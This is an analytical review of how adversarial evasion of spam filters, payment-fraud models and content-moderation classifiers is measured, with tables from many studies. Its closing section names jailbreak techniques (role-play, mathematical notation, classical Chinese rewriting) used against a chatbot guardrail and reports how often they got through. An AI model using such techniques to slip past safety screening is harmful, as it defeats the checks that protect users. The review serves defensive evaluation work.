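The attacks worked at four levels. Character attacks changed 30% of the letters in selected words, and word attacks replaced or deleted the selected words. Sentence attacks added a legitimate sentence to spam, a spam sentence to legitimate mail, or both. For the paragraph level, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. The table gives accuracy for filters trained on Enron Spam:

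| Filter | No attack | Words replaced by an "unknown word" marker | Synonyms | Inserted letters | Sentences added to both classes | Machine-written mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 96.3% | 64.4% | 85.3% | 45.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 97.4% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.8% |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 88.8% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 60.4% | 32.2% |
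| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.0% |

DistilBERT's figure for added sentences may be a copying error, since its underlying counts are identical to those for the dense network in another test. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, but this was a weak attack because many of the selected words had no synonym and stayed unchanged.

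For the word and character attacks in the table, the researchers picked words by the score the LSTM filter gave each one on its own. That partly explains why the LSTM did so badly. With two other selection methods, its accuracy under the unknown-word attack was 82% and 87% instead of 55%. But one of those methods did more damage to the dense and convolutional networks, lowering their accuracy to 75% and 81%. Testing with only one method would have made some filters look more robust than they were.

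None of these accuracies can be converted into an evasion rate. Most of the attacks altered legitimate mail as well as spam, which a spammer can't do to other people's messages. The published error counts don't help either, because their columns are probably mislabelled. True and false positives should add up to the number of flagged messages, which would change from test to test, but they total 3,247 in almost every row for Enron Spam. Hotoğlu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered message is still spam.

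Accuracy can be misleading in such tests because it combines missed phishing with false alarms. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained a simple word-based filter and DistilBERT on mail from six collections, then tested them on 275 altered emails from another source. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 64% for both, but the share of phishing emails that got through rose only from about 1% to 13% for the simple filter and 9% for DistilBERT. Most of the fall in accuracy came from the 112 legitimate emails in the test, of which the simple filter wrongly flagged 70% and DistilBERT 76%.

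The results for machine-written mail have a similar problem. Five of the six filters did worse than a coin toss, and the counts imply that each of the five put between 75% and 90% of the emails in the same class. They may have been reacting to something all the emails shared, such as a modern style unlike that of the old mail in the training data. Pairing machine-written spam with real legitimate mail from the same period would be a better test of evasion.

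### Adding withheld families and repeated runs

Hotoğlu and colleagues trained their filters only on unaltered mail, so every attack was absent from training. They didn't train any filter on some attack families and test it on another, and they report no repeated training runs. Their results therefore can't show whether training on misspelled words would help against added sentences, or whether DistilBERT would do as badly against unknown words after training with a new seed.

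A team could study the effects of both held-out attacks and repeated retraining by running a leave-one-family-out test with several seeds on the same mail. The team would alter only spam, discard messages that no longer work as spam, and sort the rest into four families: altered characters, changed words, added sentences and machine-written messages.

Each type of filter needs 25 runs, five with each of the four families withheld and five with all four in training for comparison. Six types need 150 runs for each mail collection. For each run, the team should separately choose which words to attack. This takes less than a minute with the method used for the table.

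Salman and colleagues came close to this design with text messages. They trained BERT on unaltered messages plus spam with inserted letters or invisible characters, and withheld seven other attacks. For comparison, they trained one BERT filter on no attacks and another on all nine. They used altered versions of 300 spam messages for the test. The table shows the share that each filter caught:

| Attack | Trained on no attacks | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
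|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces inside words (withheld from the middle filter) | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Look-alike letters (withheld from the middle filter) | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |

On five of the withheld attacks, including spaces inside words, the filter trained on two attacks was at most 2.3 points worse than the one trained on all nine. Most of those five attacks closely resemble inserting letters, so they were not very novel. For look-alike letters, which change the underlying character codes, the gap was 19.8 points. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a family of attacks but not to very different ones.

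In the last row, both filters had trained on invisible characters, yet the one with less attack training did 4.1 points better. This suggests that chance could produce a difference of about that size, so a gap of 2.3 points is hard to interpret. The gap for look-alike letters is too large to be sampling error, but it could still come from chance differences between training runs. The researchers report only one filter of each kind, and McCoy and colleagues' BERT models differed by far more than 20 points on some hard inputs. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the attacks used to train the comparison filter came from training or test messages, so leaked test data may have improved that filter's results.

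Salman and colleagues also combined the filter trained on two attacks with two other types of filter, and marked a message as spam if any of the three flagged it. This raised detection of look-alike letters from 79.7% to 88.6%, but the combination wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages. The researchers don't compare it with the single filter at the same false-positive rate, so part of the gain may come from flagging more messages of every kind.

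Other recent studies of spam and phishing filters also don't show how much results vary from run to run. Ahmed and Pourmoafi list their use of a single seed as a limitation. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which covers a DistilBERT filter for text messages, describes experiments with fixed seeds, which don't reveal this variation.

### What mail providers publish

Google has published a test of a change to its own spam filter. The change was to the text encoder, the part of a filter that turns words into numbers, and *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the new encoder. Many encoders split text into pieces from a fixed list, so a misspelled word can break into unfamiliar pieces. RETVec instead encodes up to 16 characters of each word directly. A small network, trained on words in 157 languages with random typos added, then gives a word and its misspellings similar numbers.

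The researchers retrained one of the models in Google's spam filter with RETVec in place of the old encoder and left everything else the same. At a false-positive rate of 0.80%, the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed, which raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. These figures imply that the evasion rate fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%. Google (2023) announced a 38% improvement in Gmail's spam detection rate, but that can't be literally true if the old model already caught almost 99% of spam. Google also cited a year of internal testing and a 19.4% drop in false positives, without explaining how it measured the drop.

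Comparing both models on the same production data at the same false-positive rate is good practice, but the published result covers whatever mix of spam was in Google's data. It gives no separate rates for attack families, and there is no sign that Google withheld any family from training. The researchers ran their published attack tests on news articles instead of email. Three character-level attacks succeeded 45% of the time against a model with RETVec and 71% against one with a standard encoder. RETVec had trained on inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped characters, so these attacks were not a new family for it.

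Bursztein and colleagues averaged results over three seeds when they compared accuracy on public datasets, and in another comparison they reported the best of three. For the Gmail model they report a single comparison, so readers can't tell how much the half-point gain might vary between training runs.

Other published figures are less informative. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite claims that Gmail and Yahoo stop 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Even if accurate, that figure covers a provider's usual mix of mail, not a new attack family.

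Outsiders can test finished spam filters but can't retrain them. Salman and colleagues sent spam to phones running three filtering apps, Mezo, SMS Shield and VeroSMS. The apps caught between 79% and 90% of the unaltered messages but only 40% to 43% after the researchers replaced letters with look-alikes. The researchers reported their findings to the developers six months before publication and received no reply.

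No mail provider appears to have published how much a spam filter's evasion rate varies when the same filter is trained several times, or the evasion rate for an attack family withheld from training. Providers may run both tests privately, since publishing the results could show spammers which tricks work.

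## Fraud detection

A fraudster controls only part of the record that a payment classifier sees, whereas a spammer can write almost anything in a message. Someone with a stolen card chooses the amount, the shop and the delivery address, but can't edit the card's history or the bank's internal risk scores. Fraud is also much rarer than spam, banks often learn of it days later, and one missed case can cost twenty times as much as another.

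### Rare cases and late labels

Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud filter, puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000. Open Banking Limited puts it at about one in 2,500 for UK payments in 2025. Stripe also says that its filter blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe's two figures imply that the filter blocks about one legitimate payment for every attempted fraud, so even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

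A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay in a real card-fraud system. The bank blocked only 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

Late labels can make a fraud filter look more effective than it is. Suppose a filter catches 80 of last week's 100 frauds, and investigators confirm all 80 immediately. Customers have so far reported only six of the 20 it missed. The measured evasion rate is 6 out of 86, or 7%, while the true rate is 20%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay unrelated to the classifier's decision or the true label only makes the estimate out of date, while a delay that depends on either one biases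 it.

Blocked payments cause the opposite error, because nobody finds out for certain whether they were fraudulent. If the current filter blocks 800 of 1,000 frauds, the approved payments contain only the other 200. A new filter that would catch the same 800 has an evasion rate of 100% on the approved payments, although its true rate is 20%. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan lists this among three major problems Stripe faced in building its system.

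One remedy is to approve a small random sample of payments whatever their score. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026), a study at an e-commerce platform, tests its models on such a sample. If a company lets through 2% of the payments it would have blocked, each one counts as 50 in the calculation. In the example, about 16 of the 800 frauds would go through, so the company would lose money to fraud and still get only a rough estimate.

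### Precision and money lost

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Precision and the detection rate (also called recall) both change as a team moves the threshold, and a precision-recall curve plots one against the other. The area under this curve, the PR-AUC, averages precision over all detection rates. A filter that scores payments at random has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of fraud in the data. A PR-AUC of 0.1 is therefore about a hundred times the chance level if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, but worse than chance if one in five is.

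Precision falls as fraud gets rarer, as it did for spam. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses 16,140 payments from a live stream. It includes all the confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so 5% of the sample is fraudulent. A filter with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 81% on that sample. Its precision would be 7% in traffic where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

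Precision and the evasion rate don't measure how much money the missed frauds cost. UK Finance (2026), a trade body, counted 248,070 cases in 2025 in which fraudsters tricked people into sending them money. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives, made up 71% of cases but cost about £670 each. Investment scams made up 6% of cases but cost about £14,900 each, so they accounted for £221.5 million of the £576.4 million lost.

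Suppose a bank handles a million payments, including 900 purchase scams of £700 each and 100 investment scams of £15,000 each. It compares two filters at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase scams missed | 190 | 70 |
| Investment scams missed | 10 | 80 |
| Evasion rate | 20% | 15% |
| Precision | 44% | 46% |
| Money lost, out of £2.13 million | £283,000 | £1,249,000 |

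Filter B has a lower evasion rate and higher precision than filter A, but it loses more than four times as much money. But money lost is a noisier measure because a few large cases dominate it. If filter A missed five more investment scams, its evasion rate would rise by half a percentage point and its losses by 27%. A team should report the evasion rate, precision and money lost together, preferably for each type of fraud.

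### Attacks that leave a valid record

Many attack programs change every number in a record slightly. In payment data, that can produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, which a bank's systems would reject before the classifier saw it. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of such impossible records affects a robustness result. They used four public datasets:

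| Dataset | Contents | Records | Share fraudulent or in default | Such cases per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | about 10 |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | about 410 |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | about 160 |
| LCLD | Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | about 5,400 |

The numbers in the last column are small because the researchers kept a random 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. The loan data records defaults, not fraud, but the researchers included it because its fields must satisfy strict rules and borrowers control only some of those fields.

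The researchers trained a small neural network, XGBoost (a popular program for gradient-boosted trees) and an ensemble that averages the scores of both with those of logistic regression, using three seeds for each. The main attack, CAPGD, follows the neural network's gradient for ten steps. Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees, so they compared the model types with Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores.

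The study uses three protocols for handling impossible records. The first keeps them all. The second runs the same attack and then discards every altered record that breaks a rule. The third repairs the record after each step of the attack, and one version of it also freezes the fields that an attacker couldn't change.

The loan data shows why repairing and discarding differ. The monthly instalment must equal

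loan amount × r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. For $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, that is $332.14. An attack that nudges all four numbers separately will almost never satisfy the formula, so the filter discards nearly everything. The repair recalculates the instalment from the other three numbers, and the attack carries on from a consistent record.

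The next table gives the neural network's PR-AUC, averaged over the three seeds. The numbers in brackets are counts of valid altered records that changed the model's prediction.

| Dataset | No attack | No constraints | Filtered afterwards | Repaired at each step | Repaired, attacker's fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
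| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | – | – |

On the loan data, a team that filtered out invalid examples after the attack would have found 3.7 valid successes on average and concluded that the network was safe. An attack that followed the rules from the start found 2,832.3 with changes of the same maximum size. It lowered the PR-AUC to 0.105, about the minimum possible when a fifth of the loans default, so the network ranked nearly every defaulted loan as less risky than nearly every repaid one.

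Freezing some fields raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 because it prevented violations of other rules. Without the freeze, about a quarter of the records whose predictions the attack changed broke one of these rules, such as by having more open accounts than total accounts. The freeze apparently didn't weaken the attack, since the published percentages imply that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both versions.

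On the online payments data, freezing fields had the opposite effect and cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on fields that a fraudster can't change. A payments team should therefore record which values are possible for each field and who controls it. CCFD has no entries in the last two columns because its publishers disguised the fields, so nobody can write rules for them.

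The counts include any changed prediction, such as a repaid loan that the model newly marks as risky. A fraudster gains only when a prediction changes from risky to safe, so the counts can't be converted into evasion rates.

### Model rankings and defences

Square Attack gave these PR-AUCs, first with no constraints and then after filtering:

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
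| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 → 0.432 | 0.037 → 0.548 | 0.063 → 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 → 0.305 | 0.179 → 0.360 | 0.139 → 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 → 0.625 | 0.109 → 0.678 | 0.074 → 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651 → 0.651 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.728 → 0.728 |

On the online payments dataset, the neural network was the most robust model without constraints and the least robust after filtering, while XGBoost went from last to first. On the loan dataset, the ensemble overtook XGBoost. On Sparkov, XGBoost stayed first and the other two models swapped places.

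The filtered ranking is weak evidence of robustness, though. On the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without an attack, so filtering had removed nearly all of the attack's effect. The researchers didn't run Square Attack with the constraints built in. Their results show that the choice of protocol can change which model a team picks, but they don't show which type of model best resists a realistic attacker.

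Square Attack may also have been too weak on CCFD, where it changed at most one prediction on average. In a partial check, another attack, HopSkipJump, reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC on that dataset to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. The paper doesn't report whether both attacks had the same limit on the size of changes, so a difference in limits could also explain the gap.

The study also compares defences. Adversarial training adds attacked records to the training data, and clipping pulls extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. For the first three datasets, the attack repaired its records and changed only the attacker's fields:

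| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD (no constraints) | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Three seeds are enough to establish that adversarial training helps on the loan data, where results barely varied between runs. The other two gains are less certain. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the gain is 0.04 ± 0.06 on IEEE-CIS and 0.08 ± 0.10 on Sparkov. Comparing the models seed by seed might narrow those margins, since the models for each seed used the same data split. The ensemble's poor scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how a gradient-based attack worked on a model that includes decision trees.

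### What the benchmark leaves untested

The study tested the defended networks with the same kind of attack used in their adversarial training, under the same size limit, so the results measure resistance only to a familiar attack. On the loan data, the defended network scored 0.316 under attack, slightly better than the undefended network's 0.308 without an attack, possibly because it had learned to recognise traces of the attack.

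Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, found a clearer case of this on Lending Club data. They changed only fields that an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income and debts, and tested each model on attacks it had trained on and on others. FGSM takes one gradient step of a fixed size, DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, and salt-and-pepper noise pushes random fields to their extremes. The table gives the AUROC of a transformer:

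| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All the attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

After training on FGSM, the model caught 94% of defaults that the attack had altered but only 68% of unaltered ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts fields by a fixed amount, and the model partly learns to recognise this shift. A dishonest borrower who made different changes wouldn't leave the same trace. Training on FGSM still helped against DeepFool, which also follows gradients, but not against salt-and-pepper noise. That noise is a poor substitute for a held-out attack because it made the models predict more defaults, which no borrower would want.

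Zeng and colleagues' 10% subsample leaves about ten frauds in each CCFD test set, so a change in the ranking of one or two payments can move the score a long way. Without any attack, the neural network's PR-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.189 between seeds. The data changed with each seed, as in Zaro's experiments, so that figure doesn't reflect training alone. The subsample also leaves very few examples of rare schemes. A scheme with 50 cases in a full dataset would have about one in the test set.

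A random split does not test how a detector handles change over time. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a detector of cheque fraud, acknowledges that its random split may train the model on frauds that happened after those in the test set. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an anomaly detector lost 46% of its PR-AUC over four successive periods without retraining, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. The choice of period also matters, since weekly frauds in *SR-Fraud* ranged from 38 to 235.

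### Withholding a fraud scheme and the months after it

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England, comes closest to testing the detection of unfamiliar schemes. Its developers simulated 308 million payments between 1.8 million accounts and added ten money-laundering schemes. They trained models on seven schemes over the first nine months, then tested them on those seven in the last three months and on the three withheld schemes.

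When it flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts using the data available to banks, XGBoost found 52% of the accounts in known schemes but only 33% of those in new ones. A model that used only payment-system data found 31% of the accounts in new schemes, while an anomaly detector that had no labelled examples found 5%.

The withheld schemes also showed that the choice of model mattered more than a test on known schemes alone would have suggested. For payment systems, replacing XGBoost with a deep-learning model raised average precision (equivalent to PR-AUC) from 0.43 to 0.47 on known schemes and from 0.10 to 0.23 on withheld ones.

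These results come from simulated crime. The published comparison also doesn't show how well the models would have done on the three new schemes after training on them, so those schemes may simply be harder to detect. One of them moves money in the same "stack" pattern as a scheme in the training data, which may have made it easier to detect.

*ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk in business software, likewise reserves the last time period and adds fraud patterns that are absent from training. A payments team could adapt the leave-one-family-out test to its own records:

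1. Sort past fraud into schemes, such as stolen cards, account takeovers, fake sellers and investment scams. Keep all payments by one fraudster or victim together.
2. Pick a cut-off date. Train only on earlier payments, using the labels that the team had on that date.
3. Delete the withheld scheme's payments from the training data. Relabelling them as legitimate would teach the model to let them through. Remove their influence from other fields too, such as the number of past complaints about a shop, and switch off any rules written for the scheme.
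4. Set the threshold on separate legitimate payments from just before the cut-off.
5. Wait until most fraud reports have arrived, then score the withheld scheme and the legitimate payments from the later months. Record the evasion rate, precision, money lost and the false-positive rate actually reached.
6. Score the same payments with a model that trained on earlier examples of the scheme, with its own threshold.
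7. Repeat with fresh seeds and resampled accounts, then withhold the next scheme.

If the team also reserves some payments from the training months, it can separate the effect of time from the effect of novelty. Here are invented evasion rates for fake sellers:

| Payments tested | Scheme in training | Scheme withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Same months as training | 10% | 40% |
| Later months | 18% | 55% |

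When the model has been trained on a scheme, the evasion rate rises from 10% to 18% over time. In the later months, withholding the scheme from training raises the rate from 18% to 55%. If fake sellers attempt 100 frauds a day and labels take ten days to arrive, the bank will miss about 370 more frauds in that time than it would with a model trained on the scheme.

With four schemes, the test needs 25 training runs, the same number as the spam design with four families. A large company could realistically do this. Stripe reported that its main fraud model took less than two hours to train after the company dropped XGBoost in 2022, so 25 consecutive runs would take about two days.

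### What payment firms and banks publish

Stripe's engineers describe studying past attacks in detail, looking for signs such as throwaway email addresses, and turning those signs into new features for the model. These features help against known kinds of attack, but they may still reflect an old scheme even after a team removes that scheme's payments from the training data.

Stripe has trained and evaluated new models daily, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Daily retraining keeps a model up to date, but Stripe would have to train several models on the same day's data to measure how much results vary between runs.

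Stripe later said that a new model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals make many payments to find out which stolen cards still work. CryptoSlate's *Stripe unveils AI foundation model for payments and deeper stablecoin integration* reports that the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%, so the evasion rate fell from 41% to 3%. That is a large improvement on a known kind of attack, but without the false-positive rates it is impossible to tell how much of it came from flagging more payments.

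InfoQ (2025) reports that the British bank Monzo's fraud platform can run new controls on historical payments without affecting live ones. Monzo (2021) mentions shadow mode, in which a new model scores live payments but doesn't decide what happens to them. Both methods can show how a model handles recent fraud, including schemes that appeared after its training.

Monzo says that moving from many specialised models to shared ones has helped it spot new kinds of attack sooner. The abstract for the PyData London talk *Multi-Task Learning for Fraud detection* (2025) reports better results on less common types of fraud. Neither statement includes an evasion rate. Leaving one type of fraud out of a shared model's training would directly test the claim about new attacks.

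Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. *Patching the Blind Spots*, for example, withholds the precision and recall of the platform's production model. No payment firm or bank appears to have published how often a real fraud scheme held out of training evaded its model, or how much that rate varied across several training runs of the same model.

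## Content moderation

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, call a single learned boundary between acceptable and unacceptable posts an incomplete target, because moderators may never agree on whether a joke is hateful, and a post that breaks one platform's rules may be acceptable on another. In fraud detection, by contrast, a bank usually finds out eventually whether a payment was fraudulent.

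Both kinds of error harm users. If a classifier misses a threat, someone receives it, and if it removes a post that broke no rule, the poster loses the chance to speak. Platforms can send uncertain posts to human reviewers, but *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that reviewers can handle only a limited number. In a test of such a system, an evasion is a violating post that stays up without review. The team should count posts sent to reviewers separately, because the reviewers decide whether those posts stay up.

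### Disputed labels, changing rules and many languages

The evasion rate depends on who decides which posts are violations. Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 posts to be violations by majority vote, and they are unanimous about 700 of them. A classifier that misses 5% of those 700 and 40% of the other 300 has an overall evasion rate of 15.5%. A team should publish both the overall rate and the rate on unanimous violations, so readers can see how many of the misses are posts that people also find hard to judge.

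A benchmark should publish its reviewers' guidelines. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says that most public benchmarks don't disclose theirs. Willner co-founded a company that develops moderation classifiers.

Some labels now come from language models. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, models tuned to follow instructions tend to label too little content as abusive, while models trained on human feedback tend to label too much. If one model labels both the training and test data, a classifier will be scored as correct when it repeats that model's mistakes, so people should label at least the test data.

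Rules also change, and a conventional classifier needs new labels for each new rule because it learns from labelled examples. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) say in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling old data is often impractical. A platform can instead give a large language model the written policy along with each post and change the rule by editing the policy, though the model may not follow the edited rule.

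At eBay, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026, *Alignment Inertia*) tested two open models from 2023 and 2024. The models classified 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts as remove or allow, first without a policy and then with a looser or a stricter one. They still removed 20–49% of the items they had originally removed when given the looser policies, and still allowed 33–90% of those they had originally allowed when given the stricter ones.

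These figures probably overstate the problem, because they appear to include posts on which the new policy required no change. For example, after the researchers fine-tuned one model on the stricter hate-speech policy, it still allowed 100 of the 127 posts it had originally allowed. Judging from the published percentages, human raters had labelled 99 of the 127 neither hateful nor offensive, so even the stricter policy would presumably allow them. The model changed its verdict on 22 of the other 28. A clearer test would have reviewers label the same posts under both policies, and would score the model separately on posts where the correct verdict changed and posts where it didn't.

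Platforms that operate in many languages need an evasion rate and a false-positive rate for each one. A threshold that flags 1% of legitimate posts in English might flag 5% in another language, and an average dominated by English would hide the difference. Willner describes performance across languages as difficult to test. Posts that mix languages need their own test set, since a classifier that handles each language well separately may still fail on the mixture. Results can also differ by the group a post targets. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services flag both too much and too little when hate speech targets particular groups.

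### One toxicity classifier trained 40 times

In 2024, Gomez and colleagues measured how much a toxicity classifier's decisions depend on the random seed used in training. They compared eight popular public classifiers and imitated the training of the most accurate one, fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter language model on 4,601 statements 40 times, with a different seed each time. The seed set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so the results don't include variation between pretrained models.

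The researchers dropped five models that made clearly more errors than the public classifier. They tested the other 35 on four datasets of toxic and harmless statements, and then did the same with a second recipe that used another base and other training data:

| | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 40 | 20 |
| Models kept | 35 | 16 |
| Statements on which at least two models disagreed (arbitrariness) | 34.2% | 23.9% |
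| Average disagreement between two models | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The arbitrariness figure of 34.2% depends heavily on the number of models, because a statement counts as disputed if even one model's label differs from the rest. If one of the 35 models labels a statement toxic and the other 34 don't, a random sample of two models has a 6% chance of including that one, a sample of five has a 14% chance, and the full set always includes it.

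With only two models, the share of disputed statements would average 8.3%, the same as the pairwise disagreement. A platform that retrained this classifier once would therefore change about one in twelve of its verdicts on these statements, not one in three. The ten-point gap between the recipes on arbitrariness is also exaggerated, because the first recipe had more than twice as many models. On pairwise disagreement, they are only 1.4 points apart.

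A clear majority of the models usually agreed on the disputed statements. Gomez and colleagues calculate that the average disagreement on them corresponds to five of the 35 models, or about 14%, opposing the rest. A vote among many models would give a stable verdict on many of these statements, though that verdict might be wrong.

The test data were also unusually difficult. The public classifier correctly labeled 83% of the statements in its own dataset's test set, but only 58% to 68% in the other three test sets. Disagreement on everyday posts may well be lower. But difficult data can't fully explain the disagreement, because the models still disagreed on 28.6% of statements from the dataset they had trained on.

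The rate of disputed verdicts varied with the target of the abuse. With the first recipe, it was about 35% for statements attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for sexist ones. With the second recipe, it was more than twice as high for racist statements as for sexist ones. Gomez and colleagues regard this variation as discrimination because some groups get less consistent protection than others. The statements came from several datasets, so part of the difference may reflect how the datasets' creators collected each kind of abuse.

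The researchers also checked whether models disagree only on statements that people disagree about. They used two more datasets in which several people had rated many of the statements. The models disagreed more often on statements that had divided the raters, but they also disagreed on some that the raters had judged unanimously. In one dataset, some statements had only one rater, so unanimity on those is meaningless. The other dataset is better evidence because it had at least eight raters per statement.

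The study suggests that someone whose post a classifier has removed could sometimes get it through by reposting it unchanged after the next retraining. It doesn't provide an evasion rate, because nobody was trying to evade these classifiers.

### Moderation by large language models

More recent studies tend to vary the prompt or the model instead of the training seed. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 playlist requests into categories such as hate and self-harm, using differently worded versions of one policy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one had almost equal accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but produced different verdicts on some requests. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), a study of factual errors by language models, calls this effect prompt multiplicity.

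A team that moderates with a language model can treat each reasonable wording of its policy like a retraining run. It can test every wording on the same attacks, at the same false-positive rate, and report the spread in evasion rates.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), several models judged posts from the social network Bluesky using versions of its policy that varied in detail. Giving the models detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged, though 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same. When violations are rare, changing a few percent of verdicts can greatly change the share of posts flagged.

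Adding examples to the prompt can have a similar effect. Mazzoni and Failla gave two commercial classifiers, Jev and Laya, earlier moderation decisions on similar posts. Jev generally became better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones, while Laya often just flagged more or fewer posts.

A platform that rents a model may not know when the model changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes over time and differences between products from the same company. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Running the same attacks and legitimate posts through a rented model every week would reveal changes in its behavior.

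Large models are too expensive to run on every post. Help Net Security reports that platforms send easy cases to smaller models and keep the large ones for ambiguous content. A post that fools the small model may never reach the large one, so a team has to measure the evasion rate of the whole system.

### A guardrail that trains on new attacks within a day

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guardrail that screens conversations with chatbots. It is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to retrain often. In August 2026, Ming, Chen and colleagues, in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), described how the company updates it:

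1. Staff confirm that a new kind of harmful prompt is getting through, describe it and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Larger language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
3. Another program checks the labels. It keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones.
4. The company retrains the guardrail from its original base on all the data kept so far.
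5. It releases the new version if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise, it trains the model further or generates new examples.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. The paper follows six rounds between April and June 2026. Three dealt with jailbreak techniques: role-play, mathematical notation, and rewriting a request in classical Chinese. The other three dealt with new subjects, such as help with gambling.

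For each jailbreak technique, the researchers also tested the guardrail on prompts from a published attack that had played no part in its training. The final version scored between 92 and 97. Those are F1 scores, not detection rates. Because the three test sets contain only harmful prompts, the guardrail can't make a false accusation on them, and the detection rate equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1). The table uses that formula to work out the evasion rates:

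| Technique | Attacks | Just before the round on this technique | Just after it | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 500 | 40% | 11% | 11% |
| Role-play | 529 | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Mathematical notation | 500 | 37% | 14% | 14% |

The last column measures how well the guardrail detects new examples of the three techniques it had already trained on. The improvement is large, but the results from before training are a better guide to how the guardrail would handle an unfamiliar technique.

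Training on other threats did little to help the classifier catch attacks that used mathematical notation. The original version missed 44% of these attacks, and the next five versions missed between 36% and 45%, with no clear trend. Some of this variation may be due to chance in training, but the paper gives only one score per version, so readers can't tell how much.

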